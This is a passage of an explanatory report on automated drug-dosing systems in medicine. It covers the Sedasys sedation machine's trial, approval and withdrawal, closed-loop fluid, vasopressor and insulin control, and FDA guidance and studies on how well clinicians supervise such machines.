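| Doctors' satisfaction, colonoscopy (out of 100) | 92 | 76 |

The difference in oxygen loss was statistically significant for colonoscopy (p = 0.004) but not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). One site accounted for about 70% of the control group's total colonoscopy score. Without that site and another with high scores, the averages fall to roughly 2 and 23. The FDA found that the advantage remained significant, but it was small in absolute terms at most sites.

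The adverse-event count favors Sedasys more than the monitor readings do. Investigators reported oxygen loss as an adverse event, and attributed it to the sedative, in one Sedasys patient and 27 control patients. The monitors recorded low oxygen in 35 Sedasys patients and 80 control patients. The investigators knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have been quicker to report a problem with the older drugs. The Sedasys episodes may also have been milder.

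Deep sedation, however, was more common with Sedasys, with twelve cases against five in the control group. The difference could be chance, but the cases included general anesthesia in five Sedasys patients and one control patient. The company replied that none of the five had stopped breathing or had a drop in blood oxygen. No Sedasys patient had a serious adverse event, but with 496 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 165.

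According to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System; Ethicon Endo-Surgery, Incorporated's Petition for Review* (2011), the two sides also disagreed about what Sedasys should be compared with. The agency's device center wanted it compared with propofol given by someone trained in general anesthesia. Ethicon said it had chosen the treatment that the machine would replace. That choice was reasonable for hospitals still using midazolam, but much of the hoped-for saving came from replacing anesthesiologists, and the trial could not show whether patients would be as safe without one.

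### Five years to approval

The FDA received the application in March 2008 and agreed to speed up its review. In May 2009 an advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval with conditions, but the agency refused. FDAnews' *J&J's Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter* (2012) dates the refusal to October 2009, but the FDA's notice dates the "not approvable" letter to February 26, 2010, and the formal denial to October 26, 2010.

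The agency objected mainly that the cases of deep sedation did not justify letting a new group of staff give propofol. Ethicon proposed to train them, but nobody had tested whether the training led to safe results. Tsikitas reports in *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* that a company spokeswoman said the letter did not mean the FDA had found the system unsafe.

Ethicon appealed, and the FDA scheduled a hearing before a panel of outside experts for December 2011. The two sides settled first. As The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reported, the company withdrew its appeal and the agency agreed to review the application again. It approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013, with these restrictions:

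- Patients had to be adults who were healthy or had only mild illness, having a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy.
- The team member giving the sedation needed special training and could have no other task during the procedure.
- An anesthesia professional had to be on site and available for emergencies.

The FDA was willing to drop the last restriction if two further studies went well. In the first, with 866 patients, staff had to respond to every alarm for low oxygen, and one confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place. The second was to follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anesthesia professional had to rescue someone. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would also keep the restriction in place.

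This was a sensible way to widen the machine's use, because the agency set the test in advance and made it hard to pass. But it depended on the product staying on the market long enough for the studies to finish. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated, so they never settled whether the anesthesia professional needed to be there.

### A year in Seattle

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle began using Sedasys in September 2014 and became its main user. Lin and colleagues compared 2,677 colonoscopies from the first year with 2,286 from the year before, when the hospital used midazolam and fentanyl. Patients spent an average of 31 minutes in the recovery room instead of 46, and 83% arrived awake instead of 49%. Doctors completed about 99% of colonoscopies in both periods.

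Two Sedasys patients briefly needed ventilation through a mask. The paper reports no serious harm from sedation, although its definition of a serious event includes mask ventilation. Staff called an anesthesiologist in one of these cases, but the anesthesiologist did not have to treat the patient. Zero rescues in 2,677 procedures is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 890, close to the limit of one in 1,000 that the larger FDA study was designed to test. Five of the authors had been consultants for Sedasys. The hospital had no complication data for the earlier patients.

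In May 2015 Ethicon began a recall of Sedasys in the FDA's most serious class. According to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, hospitals had damaged the control unit's plastic by disinfecting it in ways the instructions did not specify. The company denied that safety concerns played any part in its decision to leave the market ten months later.

### Who paid and who saved

AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys*, published soon after the withdrawal, describes the payment problem. Insurers typically paid a hospital or clinic a fixed amount for the procedure, including sedation supplies. An anesthesia professional billed separately, for $600 to $2,000, whereas the $150 to $200 per patient for Sedasys came out of the fixed payment. The machine could cost up to another $200,000.

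If an anesthesiologist would have charged $1,000, using Sedasys instead saved the insurer that whole fee but added perhaps $175 to the hospital's costs. A hospital that switched from midazolam to Sedasys also took on a new cost, mainly in exchange for faster recovery.

Faster recovery saves some money. Virginia Mason cut overtime in its recovery room by 32%, which saved over $14,000 a month. But at $150 per procedure, Sedasys would have cost about $33,000 a month for the colonoscopies alone, so the overtime savings would not have covered it. The hospital may have gained in other ways, for example by treating more patients.

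One buyer's behavior supports this explanation. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California at first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient. After seeing the extra cost and longer setup, it used the machine only for patients who were hard to sedate with the older drugs. Andrew Ross, who led gastroenterology at Virginia Mason, said the company described its decision to the hospital as purely economic.

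Poor sales were the immediate reason for the withdrawal, but they don't explain why hospitals weren't interested. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring, and a month earlier it had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business, according to Gapinski in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. The restructuring helps explain why the company gave up so soon after the launch. Another owner might have waited for payment rules to change.

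### Was the sedation too light?

Mahmoud and Mason (2018) argue in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* that Sedasys failed because it could not deepen sedation by itself, dosed too slowly for quick upper endoscopies, and was approved only for moderate sedation. Before the launch, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) had warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that endoscopy often requires deep sedation and that the machine might even raise costs.

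The complaint about speed is plausible. In Ethicon's early studies, which covered both procedures, the average procedure took less than seven minutes. A three-minute loading dose and a three-minute wait between increases leave little time to correct a starting rate that is too low.

American doctors who work with anesthesia professionals are also used to much deeper sedation. *High Incidence of Burst Suppression during Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Colonoscopy* measured the brain waves of 119 patients given propofol for a colonoscopy. All but one reached a level consistent with general anesthesia, which was deeper than intended. Doctors used to patients who lie completely still might well have disliked Sedasys, even if such deep sedation was unnecessary.

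However, the doctors who used Sedasys were mostly satisfied with it. *The First US Clinical Experience With Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation* (Lin, Kozarek and colleagues, 2017) compared 244 patients on Sedasys with 328 on the older drugs. About 2% of each group were clearly undersedated. Doctors rated Sedasys higher than the older drugs on several measures for colonoscopy, but only on recovery for upper endoscopy. Light sedation was therefore probably a drawback for upper endoscopy and for doctors used to deep propofol sedation, but not for doctors switching from midazolam.

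### Opposition and restrictions

The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed replacing its members with a machine. After the approval, it set up a committee to examine the restrictions and planned to meet the company about supervision and training, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review. MIT Technology Review reported that the society dropped its opposition once the company agreed to limit the machine to procedures such as colonoscopy, though the application the FDA refused in 2010 already covered only colonoscopy and upper endoscopy. The magazine said it was unclear how much the dispute had hurt sales.

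The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* treats this opposition as a root cause and concludes that companies should not develop such products without the support of expert groups. That lesson fits this case poorly, because the trial's lead investigator, a paid consultant to the company, said anesthesiologists had been key participants in development, and the FDA based its refusal on the trial's results and the untested training. Opposition may have made the agency more cautious, but there is no direct evidence that it stopped hospitals from buying the machine.

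The restriction to fairly healthy patients was probably not decisive either. Johnson & Johnson estimated in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) that 15 million Americans were candidates for the two procedures. Even if most of them had been too ill for Sedasys, several million would have been left. The requirement for an anesthesia professional on site probably mattered more. It excluded clinics that had none, and hospitals that had one could usually let that person give the propofol and bill the insurer.

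### The same rules without the machine

After Virginia Mason lost Sedasys, its nurses began giving propofol with ordinary programmable pumps toward the end of 2016, following the same dosing and safety protocol. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2021) presents this as a new way to sedate patients without an anesthesiologist. A nurse, rather than the machine, now has to notice that the patient has stopped breathing and turn off the pump. The hospital accepted this, which suggests that it had valued Sedasys largely as an approved way to use propofol, and less for the automatic stop.

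The FDA's database now lists the Sedasys approval under another company, Scott Laboratories, but no similar machine appears to have reached the US market since. Research on sedation by nurses continues, though *Nurse-Administered Sedation in Digestive Endoscopy*, a review of five years of studies, could include only one randomized trial.

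## How far has intensive care closed the loop?

The systems that hospitals use for fluids and insulin in very ill patients only recommend a dose, and a clinician decides whether to give it. No company appears to sell a machine that adjusts norepinephrine by itself, although in small trials such machines kept blood pressure on target far longer than nurses and doctors did. Nobody has shown that automating any of these three treatments saves lives.

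### Reading the pulse to decide on fluid

Extra fluid helps a patient during major surgery only if the heart can pump it onward. Too little fluid can leave organs short of oxygen, and too much can collect in the lungs. Anesthesiologists find it hard to judge whether extra fluid will help. *Investigating the effectiveness of an intraoperative decision support guided fluid therapy intervention* (Coeckelenbergh, Delaporte and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 30% of the fluid boluses anesthesiologists start produce the intended rise in stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat.

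A breathing machine happens to provide a test. Each breath it pushes into the lungs briefly changes how much blood returns to the heart. A well-filled heart pumps almost the same amount throughout, but the output of an underfilled heart rises and falls with each breath. Software can estimate this stroke volume variation (SVV) from the pulse wave in an artery:

$$\text{SVV} = \frac{SV_{\max} - SV_{\min}}{SV_{\text{mean}}} \times 100\%$$

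If a patient's stroke volume swings between 60 and 75 ml, stroke volume variation (SVV) is 22%, and more fluid will probably help. Once a bolus has narrowed the swing to between 76 and 82 ml, SVV is under 8%, and another bolus would add little. *Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery* (Rinehart, Lilot and colleagues, 2015) uses 12% as the dividing line. The test is unreliable in patients with an irregular heartbeat, which also makes stroke volume vary.

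Joseph Rinehart, Maxime Cannesson and their colleagues built a closed loop on this principle. *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* describes how it gives fluid without human intervention until stroke volume stops improving. *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness* (Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues, 2011) reports an early test in which 20 anesthesiologists treated a simulated patient who lost two liters of blood in 20 minutes. When they repeated the case a week later, the controller secretly gave the fluids, ignoring their orders, and intervened significantly earlier than they had.

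The evidence from real patients is thinner. Gairola and colleagues report that in the 2015 study, patients on the closed loop spent more of the operation with a low SVV than similar patients under manual care, but the researchers matched the patients rather than randomizing them. In *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* (2017), researchers bled seven healthy volunteers on three visits and replaced the fluid using a standard formula, a system that advised a clinician, or a system that acted alone. Both computer-guided methods were more efficient than the formula, so much of the benefit may come from the calculation rather than from letting the machine give the dose.

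The commercial product, Assisted Fluid Management, only gives advice. Edwards Lifesciences sells it as software for its patient monitors, and it grew out of the same group's closed-loop algorithms, according to the *Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019*. The software first predicts a patient's response to fluid from data on earlier patients, then adjusts its thresholds according to how the patient responded to each bolus. When it predicts that a bolus will help, it prompts the clinician to consider one.

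The software was on sale by 2019 and received US authorization in November 2020, according to Innolitics. The FDA's *Classification of the Adjunctive Open Loop Fluid Therapy Recommender* (2024) put this type of device in the moderate-risk class. Under the definition in the FDA's *Product Classification*, the device is not meant to direct therapy independently. In December 2025 the FDA cleared an updated monitor that includes the software, for adults having surgery. Under that clearance, clinicians still decide on each bolus and should not base any treatment decision on the software's suggestion alone.

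### Adjusting norepinephrine from an arterial line

A vasopressor loop has a simpler task, because it measures the quantity it controls. A catheter in an artery reports blood pressure with every heartbeat. Felippe and colleagues give the dosing rule from an early system for cesarean sections, which used a related drug, phenylephrine:

$$I = 3\,(10 - e), \qquad 0 \le I \le 60$$

$I$ is the infusion rate in milliliters an hour and $e$ is how far pressure is above target, in percent. At the target, the pump runs at 30 ml an hour. It reaches its maximum of 60 ml an hour when pressure is 10% too low and stops when pressure is 10% too high. Norepinephrine loops for major surgery mostly use PID control, the three-term method also used in some insulin systems, with extra limits on the dose and how fast it may change.

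The *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes a controller for a norepinephrine-like drug that was tested in 250 simulated cases with a target mean blood pressure of 70 mmHg. It kept pressure within 5 mmHg of the target 99.5% of the time when the patient was stable and 88.6% of the time when the patient's condition varied.

The human trials are small. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, found six randomized trials with 215 patients in total:

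| Patients | Number | Manual control by | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| In intensive care after major abdominal surgery | 53 | Nurses | 2 hours |
| In intensive care after heart surgery | 37 | Nurses | 2 hours |
| In intensive care with severe brain injury | 18 | Nurses | 4 hours |
| During abdominal or orthopedic surgery | 38 | Clinicians following a protocol | The operation |
| During abdominal surgery | 30 | Clinicians | The operation |
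| In septic shock, coming off norepinephrine | 39 | Intensive care doctors | Until the drug stopped |

Across the first five trials, the share of time that blood pressure was in the target range was 34 percentage points higher with the closed loop (95% confidence interval 20 to 47), and the share of time it was too low was 18 points lower (8 to 29). Over two hours, that is about 41 more minutes in the target range and 22 fewer minutes of low pressure.

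The gain in time on target overstates the benefit because the targets were so narrow. In the heart surgery trial, the target was 65 to 75 mmHg, so the time a nurse kept a patient at 78 counted as off target. Time at low pressure is the better measure, and the loop did much better on that too. According to *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, pressure was below 65 mmHg for 1.4% of the time (about two minutes) with the loop and 12.5% (about 15 minutes) with nurses.

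The trials did not show that patients recovered better with the loop. Time in intensive care was similar in both groups. The risk of major complications was 0.73 times as high with the loop, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so the loops could have prevented most complications or more than tripled them. Three of the five trials took place in intensive care, according to a table by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues, although they say the pressure results come entirely from surgical settings. Those three trials lasted only two to four hours, whereas patients in intensive care may need norepinephrine for days.

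Rinehart and Cannesson founded a company, Perceptive Medical, to bring a vasopressor loop to market. According to MTEC's *Perceptive Medical*, the FDA has given it a Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sales. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) describes the device as still in development. Felippe and colleagues report that most vasopressor loops need custom connections between devices that ordinary hospitals don't have. They add that the regulatory route is unclear in most countries, and that the cost of proving such a device safe has so far outweighed the likely profit.

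### Glucose in people who aren't eating lunch

Severe illness can raise glucose even in people without diabetes. Most patients in intensive care get insulin through a vein, where it works faster than under the skin, and liquid food through a tube or drip, so they have no sudden meals. But their response to insulin can change within hours as their illness or steroid dose changes, and sedated patients can't report feeling shaky or confused.

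An insulin system at home gets a glucose reading every five minutes, while nurses in intensive care typically draw blood every few hours. A nurse is therefore already at the bedside for each new reading, and confirming the dose takes little extra effort. This probably helps explain why glucose control in intensive care has remained advisory while home systems became automatic.

Doctors also disagreed about the right target. In 2001 a trial of 1,548 surgical patients in Leuven, Belgium, found that keeping blood glucose at 80 to 110 mg/dL reduced deaths, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. A second Leuven trial, in 1,200 medical patients, found fewer complications but no reduction in deaths. Many hospitals adopted tight glucose control anyway.

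*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand before and after the NICE-SUGAR* reports that tight control significantly increased deaths in NICE-SUGAR, a later and much larger trial with 6,104 patients. The comparison group had a looser target of up to 180 mg/dL. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* reports that two American medical associations changed their recommended range for critically ill patients to 140 to 180 mg/dL in 2009.

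In 2005, a controller that held every patient at 95 mg/dL would have scored well on time in target, but it might have been doing harm. The deaths could also have come from how hospitals pursued the target. Patients in NICE-SUGAR who had low glucose were more likely to die, and inaccurate meters and untested dosing rules may have caused some of those low-glucose episodes. If the method was at fault, better software could make tight control safe.

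### What the glucose software achieved

The Leuven group tested this idea with LOGIC-Insulin, a program that forecasts glucose from past readings, insulin doses, nutrition and steroids. It recommends an insulin dose and the time of the next blood sample, and a nurse must confirm each dose. In *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2017), Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues randomly assigned 1,550 patients at three hospitals to the program or to nurses using their own judgment.

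| Result | LOGIC-Insulin | Nurses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in target range | 67% | 47% |
| Patients with glucose below 40 mg/dL | 7 of 777 | 9 of 773 |
| Average time between blood samples | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Deaths within 90 days | 91 | 89 |

The program improved blood sugar control without causing severe lows more often, but it required about ten blood samples a day instead of eight, which may account for some of the improvement. The gain was smallest in Leuven, where the program's methods came from and nurses already kept blood sugar at an average of 109 mg/dL. It was largest in Amsterdam, which used a wider target of 90 to 145 mg/dL and where the average under nurses was 150. The program thus helped partly by making Leuven's expertise available elsewhere.

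Nurses changed fewer than 2% of the recommended doses. The researchers judged only 14 of the 147 large changes justified, or about one per 1,500 recommendations. However, having to confirm doses may also have led nurses to catch mistakes in the data they had entered.

*Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* describes a later trial, TGC-fast, in which LOGIC-Insulin guided tight control. Results from more than 9,000 patients, published in 2023, showed no significant difference in deaths between tight and looser control. Software therefore seems to have removed much of the danger seen in NICE-SUGAR without producing a survival benefit.

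Dubois and colleagues wrote that a growing number of intensive care units were using two similar programs, EndoTool and STAR, and were controlling glucose better as a result. STAR makes forecasts, as LOGIC-Insulin does, while EndoTool mainly reacts to readings. A study of another program, Space GlucoseControl, in two European units also found that it added to the nurses' workload. All these programs guide a nurse's dosing. In 2017, most of the evidence for them came from small trials or from hospitals' experience after adopting them.

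### When normal blood pressure hides bleeding

Low blood pressure can mean that the vessels have widened, that the patient has lost blood, that the heart is failing or that the anesthetic is too deep. A vasopressor is the right treatment for widened vessels but only a temporary measure for blood loss. A controller that measures only blood pressure can't tell these causes apart.

Suppose a patient starts bleeding internally during an operation while a loop holds mean pressure at 70 mmHg. Pressure is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels:

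| Stage | Heart's output (liters/min) | Resistance (mmHg per liter/min) | Pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bleeding | 5.0 | 14.0 | 70 |
| Early bleeding, norepinephrine unchanged | 4.0 | 14.0 | 56 |
| Early bleeding, loop on | 4.0 | 17.5 | 70 |
| Later bleeding, loop on | 3.0 | 23.3 | 70 |

With a fixed infusion, the drop to 56 sets off an alarm, and the anesthesiologist looks for the cause. With the loop on, the pressure display stays at 70 while blood flow falls by 40%. Eventually the controller reaches its maximum dose or the vessels can't narrow any further, and pressure collapses. By then the patient has lost much more blood. These numbers are simplified. They leave out that the body also narrows its own vessels and that norepinephrine pushes some blood from the veins back to the heart, both of which help to hide the loss.

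An anesthesiologist who kept raising the norepinephrine dose by hand would also mask the bleeding. But they would have to adjust the pump each time, and a third increase in ten minutes would warn them of a problem. A closed loop can provide the same warning by sounding an alarm when the dose climbs quickly, even if blood pressure is normal.

Another remedy is to measure more than pressure. Sasaki, Uemura and colleagues (2026) built a system that also estimates the heart's output and uses it to calculate vessel resistance and blood volume separately (*Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy*). It gives norepinephrine when resistance is too low and fluid when volume is too low. In the example, it would find normal resistance and low volume, so it would start with fluid.

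The researchers tested it in eight dogs with shock caused by a bacterial toxin, and it restored blood pressure and cardiac output within five minutes. But the dogs weren't bleeding, and the team calibrated the output estimate with a flow probe around the aorta, which would require opening a patient's chest. Even if it correctly diagnosed low volume, that wouldn't stop a bleed, and the patient may need blood and a surgeon rather than more clear fluid.

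Military researchers are particularly interested in this problem because medics may have many bleeding patients at once. In *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026) used a test bench to compare ten vasopressor controllers for bleeding patients. They regard fluid as the main therapy and vasopressors as an addition for patients who don't respond to it.

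### Routine care and competing loops

Ordinary nursing can also mislead a controller. The pressure sensor for an arterial line has to be level with the heart. If it is fixed to a pole and someone raises the bed by 10 cm, the reading rises by about 7 mmHg. A loop with a target of 70 would then cut norepinephrine until the true pressure was about 63, below the usual minimum of 65. Flushing the line also disturbs the reading. A glucose controller can be misled when nobody enters a change in nutrition, which is why LOGIC-Insulin warns about possible entry errors.

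Finger cuffs need no catheter but are easier to disturb. They also lose accuracy when the vessels in the finger narrow, and vasopressors cause this narrowing. A more elaborate controller can increase the effect of measurement errors. Felippe and colleagues describe a cesarean system that was upgraded to respond to the trend in blood pressure. Its typical error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, probably because it treated noise in the finger-cuff signal as real change.

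When two loops treat the same patient, each one changes what the other measures. If an anesthesia loop gives more propofol, blood pressure falls and a vasopressor loop adds norepinephrine. Both loops stay on target while the patient receives more and more of both drugs. Norepinephrine can also lower stroke volume variation (SVV) by pushing blood toward the heart, so a fluid loop guided by SVV may withhold fluid from a bleeding patient.

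Designers can coordinate the loops with shared rules. Sasaki and colleagues' system starts a second vasopressor, vasopressin, when norepinephrine passes 1 microgram per kilogram per minute, but begins to withdraw it only when norepinephrine falls below 0.5 and blood pressure is near its target. Without the gap between these thresholds, the system could keep switching vasopressin on and off. Coordinating the loops also creates work for staff. One system for heart surgery controlled four drugs at once and kept blood pressure within 20% of target for 79% of the operation, compared with 66% by hand, but it needed extensive setup and constant supervision.

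### Trials large enough to count deaths

A trial needs about 6,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, which is 30 times as many as all six vasopressor trials combined. NICE-SUGAR was about the size needed, and it overturned a practice that two smaller trials had encouraged. Better pressure control is a good reason to expect a benefit from a vasopressor loop, but establishing one would take a trial of similar size.

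The closest attempt is PEFLA, a trial of fluid management described by Coeckelenbergh and colleagues. The researchers plan to enroll 2,000 high-risk patients having major abdominal surgery at 16 hospitals in France, Belgium, Canada and the United States. Each hospital starts with its usual care and switches at a randomly chosen time to Assisted Fluid Management, software that recommends fluid boluses. The trial can be smaller than one that counts only deaths because it counts major complications as well, and the researchers expect 46.5% of patients under usual care to have at least one of these outcomes. It is designed to detect a reduction of about a fifth in that rate. An anesthesiologist still gives every bolus, so PEFLA will test the software's advice rather than automatic dosing.

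## What is the human's job while the machine is dosing?

While a controller is dosing, a person is supposed to watch for problems it can't detect and take over when it stops. The FDA recommends that manufacturers test whether users can do this before relying on them as a safeguard. Doctors in a simulation stopped most dangerous doses when asked to judge each one, but other research suggests people are much worse at noticing a rare failure in a machine that usually works.

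### Handing control over and back

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers closed loops for insulin, anesthesia, blood pressure, breathing and body temperature. It is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law.

The agency recommends that each device have entrance criteria, meaning the information it needs about the patient and its own state before automatic control can begin. The 670G, for example, required a recent fingerstick. Exit criteria consist mostly of a report on the patient and the device that the user gets when automatic control ends.

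The handover also has to work in the other direction, from user to machine. Suppose a pump drops out of automatic mode and its user injects 4 units of insulin with a pen. If the controller has no record of the dose when it restarts, it will leave those 4 units out of its estimate of insulin on board. In someone with a correction factor of 50, they can lower glucose by 200 mg/dL. The FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given while automatic mode was off.

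During automatic control, the device should show its current mode and its past and present doses. It should also warn the user when it nears a limit, for example when it has delivered the maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching its target. Otherwise the user might miss a problem the controller is masking, such as hidden bleeding.

The human's job can include switching modes. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* points out that anesthesiologists using automated systems still do this by hand as patients go to sleep and wake up. Japan's anesthesiology society has published standards for the hospitals and doctors that use these systems.

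### The four hazards

The FDA asks manufacturers to plan for four ways in which automation can weaken its users:

- Automation bias is believing the machine without checking, as when a nurse confirms an insulin dose that the software calculated from a mistyped reading.
- Complacency is watching less often or less carefully because the machine seems reliable.
- Loss of situational awareness is no longer knowing the state of the patient or the device. An anesthesiologist might not realize that a controller has tripled the norepinephrine.
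- Skill degradation is losing the ability to do a task that the machine now does. English clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems* worried about this in people with diabetes.

One of the FDA's remedies is practice sessions in which trainees experience these problems, including automation that fails and alarms that don't sound. PSNet's *Automation failures and patient safety* summarizes a review of failures in anesthesiology that also recommends training and a demonstration of competence. But a practice session may not help much if the first real failure comes three years later.

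The FDA's most important recommendation here is that manufacturers whose instructions tell the user to recognize a danger and step in should provide test results showing that the user is an adequate safeguard. A simulation may not be enough, because the agency accepts that some user errors appear only in real use.

The guidance gives no specific advice on how to design clinical trials. *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* (Lenz, 2022) had noted that the draft put little emphasis on clinical testing. The guidance also leaves machine learning largely to case-by-case discussion with the agency, though manufacturers should still describe the model and its training, and explain how the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. It does not specify how well users must be able to predict a learned controller's behavior to supervise it.

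### The engineering standard

For many technical details, the FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. The standard covers alarms, fallback modes, data logs and the disturbances a controller must handle. Manufacturers can use an equivalent method instead.

The standard also has manufacturers specify how the system responds to change. Suppose a clinician raises a blood pressure target from 65 to 75 mmHg, and pressure climbs to 82 before settling at 76. The overshoot is 7 mmHg and the remaining error is 1. A clinician who knows this is normal for the device is less likely to interfere at 82, and more likely to worry if pressure stays there. The instructions should also give users a "mental model" of the device good enough to recognize when it is reaching its limits.

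### Two ways to count levels of automation

Parvinian and colleagues, who wrote up an FDA workshop on these devices, proposed four levels of automation. Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, summarize them:

1. A person controls the treatment manually.
2. A person sets the target and the system pursues it.
3. The system also sets the target.
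4. The system also chooses the type of treatment and decides when to start and stop it.

None of the ten fluid systems that Avital and colleagues reviewed was above level two.

In *Remote Control of Medical Devices*, Goldman (2023) instead adapts levels 0 to 5 from the scale used for self-driving cars. End-tidal gas control is level 2, where the clinician has to keep watching. An artificial pancreas is level 3, where the human only has to be ready to take over when the system signals.

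Parvinian's scale depends on who chooses the goal, and Goldman's depends largely on who keeps watch. An insulin system with a fixed target ranks low on Parvinian's scale and fairly high on Goldman's. The car scale is more useful for judging safety, but its level 3 assumes that the machine can detect when it needs human help. A controller whose sensor reads 80 mg/dL too high may detect no fault and never alert anyone.

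### Six systems compared

The times in the last column are rough and assume that the pump or gas machine still works.

| System | Who sets the goal | Who may raise the dose | Who may lower it | When something goes wrong | How soon a human must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Medtronic; user can raise it temporarily | Controller (basal), user (boluses) | Controller, user | Steady basal rate, then manual mode | Within 90 minutes to keep automatic control |
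| Control-IQ | Tandem; user can choose sleep or exercise settings | Controller, user | Controller, user | Programmed basal rate after 20 minutes without readings | Usually within hours |
| Fully closed loop (AndroidAPS) | User | Controller, user | Controller, user | Programmed basal rate after about 30 minutes | By the next meal |
| Sedasys | Doctor, as a starting infusion rate | Clinician | Machine, clinician | Propofol stops if breathing stops | Within minutes |
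| End-tidal gas control | Anesthesiologist | Software, anesthesiologist | Software, anesthesiologist | Anesthesiologist adjusts the gas by hand | Within minutes |
| Assisted Fluid Management | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician ignores the advice | Before every bolus |

Humans set the goal for all of these systems. Rinehart and colleagues defend this division of labor by arguing that computers don't lose concentration, but that choosing a target for a particular patient takes judgment. In the first two insulin systems, however, the manufacturer exercised most of that judgment without knowing the patient. Medtronic's newer controller lets users choose a target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL, according to Innolitics.

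A machine with less expert supervision can have more authority to act. Assisted Fluid Management can't give any fluid, even with an anesthesiologist in the room, while Control-IQ can give insulin to someone who is alone and asleep. This is partly because of how quickly a patient needs help when something goes wrong. If Control-IQ loses its sensor, the programmed basal rate will usually keep the user safe for hours, whereas a sedated patient who stops breathing needs help within minutes.

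The fallback therefore has to be safe without the controller. This is less certain on Omnipod 5. According to a comparison from Stony Brook Medicine, the algorithm sets the fixed basal rate used in the system's limited mode. If the algorithm has learned a rate that is too high, the fallback may keep delivering too much insulin.

### Do clinicians stop a bad dose?

*Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Each doctor chose fluid and vasopressor doses for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor then saw an AI system's recommended doses and decided whether to stop them from taking effect automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with sudden changes to doses that were far too high or too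 low.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the times they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Some of these refusals probably reflect real disagreement, since the doctors' own doses varied widely even when they had the same information.

A third of the recommendations required an unusual response, which is far more than a doctor would meet in practice. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who intervened at the same rates would stop about eight of them, along with 287 safe ones. With that many needless interventions, doctors would either switch the system off or learn to intervene less, which would probably let more unsafe doses through.

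Eye tracking showed that doctors looked longer at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanation, the patient's chart or the vital signs. They seem to have reacted to a strange number without investigating it, so they might well miss a dose that was only 30% too high. When the "nurse" challenged their decisions, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted an unsafe dose.

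Anesthesiologists can be reluctant to accept a machine's advice. In *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, anesthesiologists accepted 80% of the fluid boluses the system proposed. The researchers had hoped for more than 95% in nearly every patient, and they stopped recruiting after the rate fell short in eight of the first 19. The refusals may have been good judgment or habit. By contrast, nurses almost always accepted LOGIC-Insulin's doses.

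### A supervisor who is rarely needed

In these studies, clinicians judged one proposed dose at a time, but someone supervising a closed loop has to notice a problem without being asked. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research showing that people are more likely to miss failures when a machine is highly reliable. This is true of both experts and novices. In one study, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

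Anesthesiologists can therefore become worse supervisors as the controller improves. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error in one operation in 1,000 and the anesthesiologist catches 90% of these errors, so that one patient in 10,000 is exposed to an uncorrected error. If an improved controller errs in only one operation in 5,000, but the anesthesiologist now catches just 40% of the errors, 1.2 patients in 10,000 are exposed. These numbers are invented, and a better controller may often reduce the overall risk despite the loss of attention. But a manufacturer can't calculate the new risk by assuming that anesthesiologists will catch the same share of errors as before.

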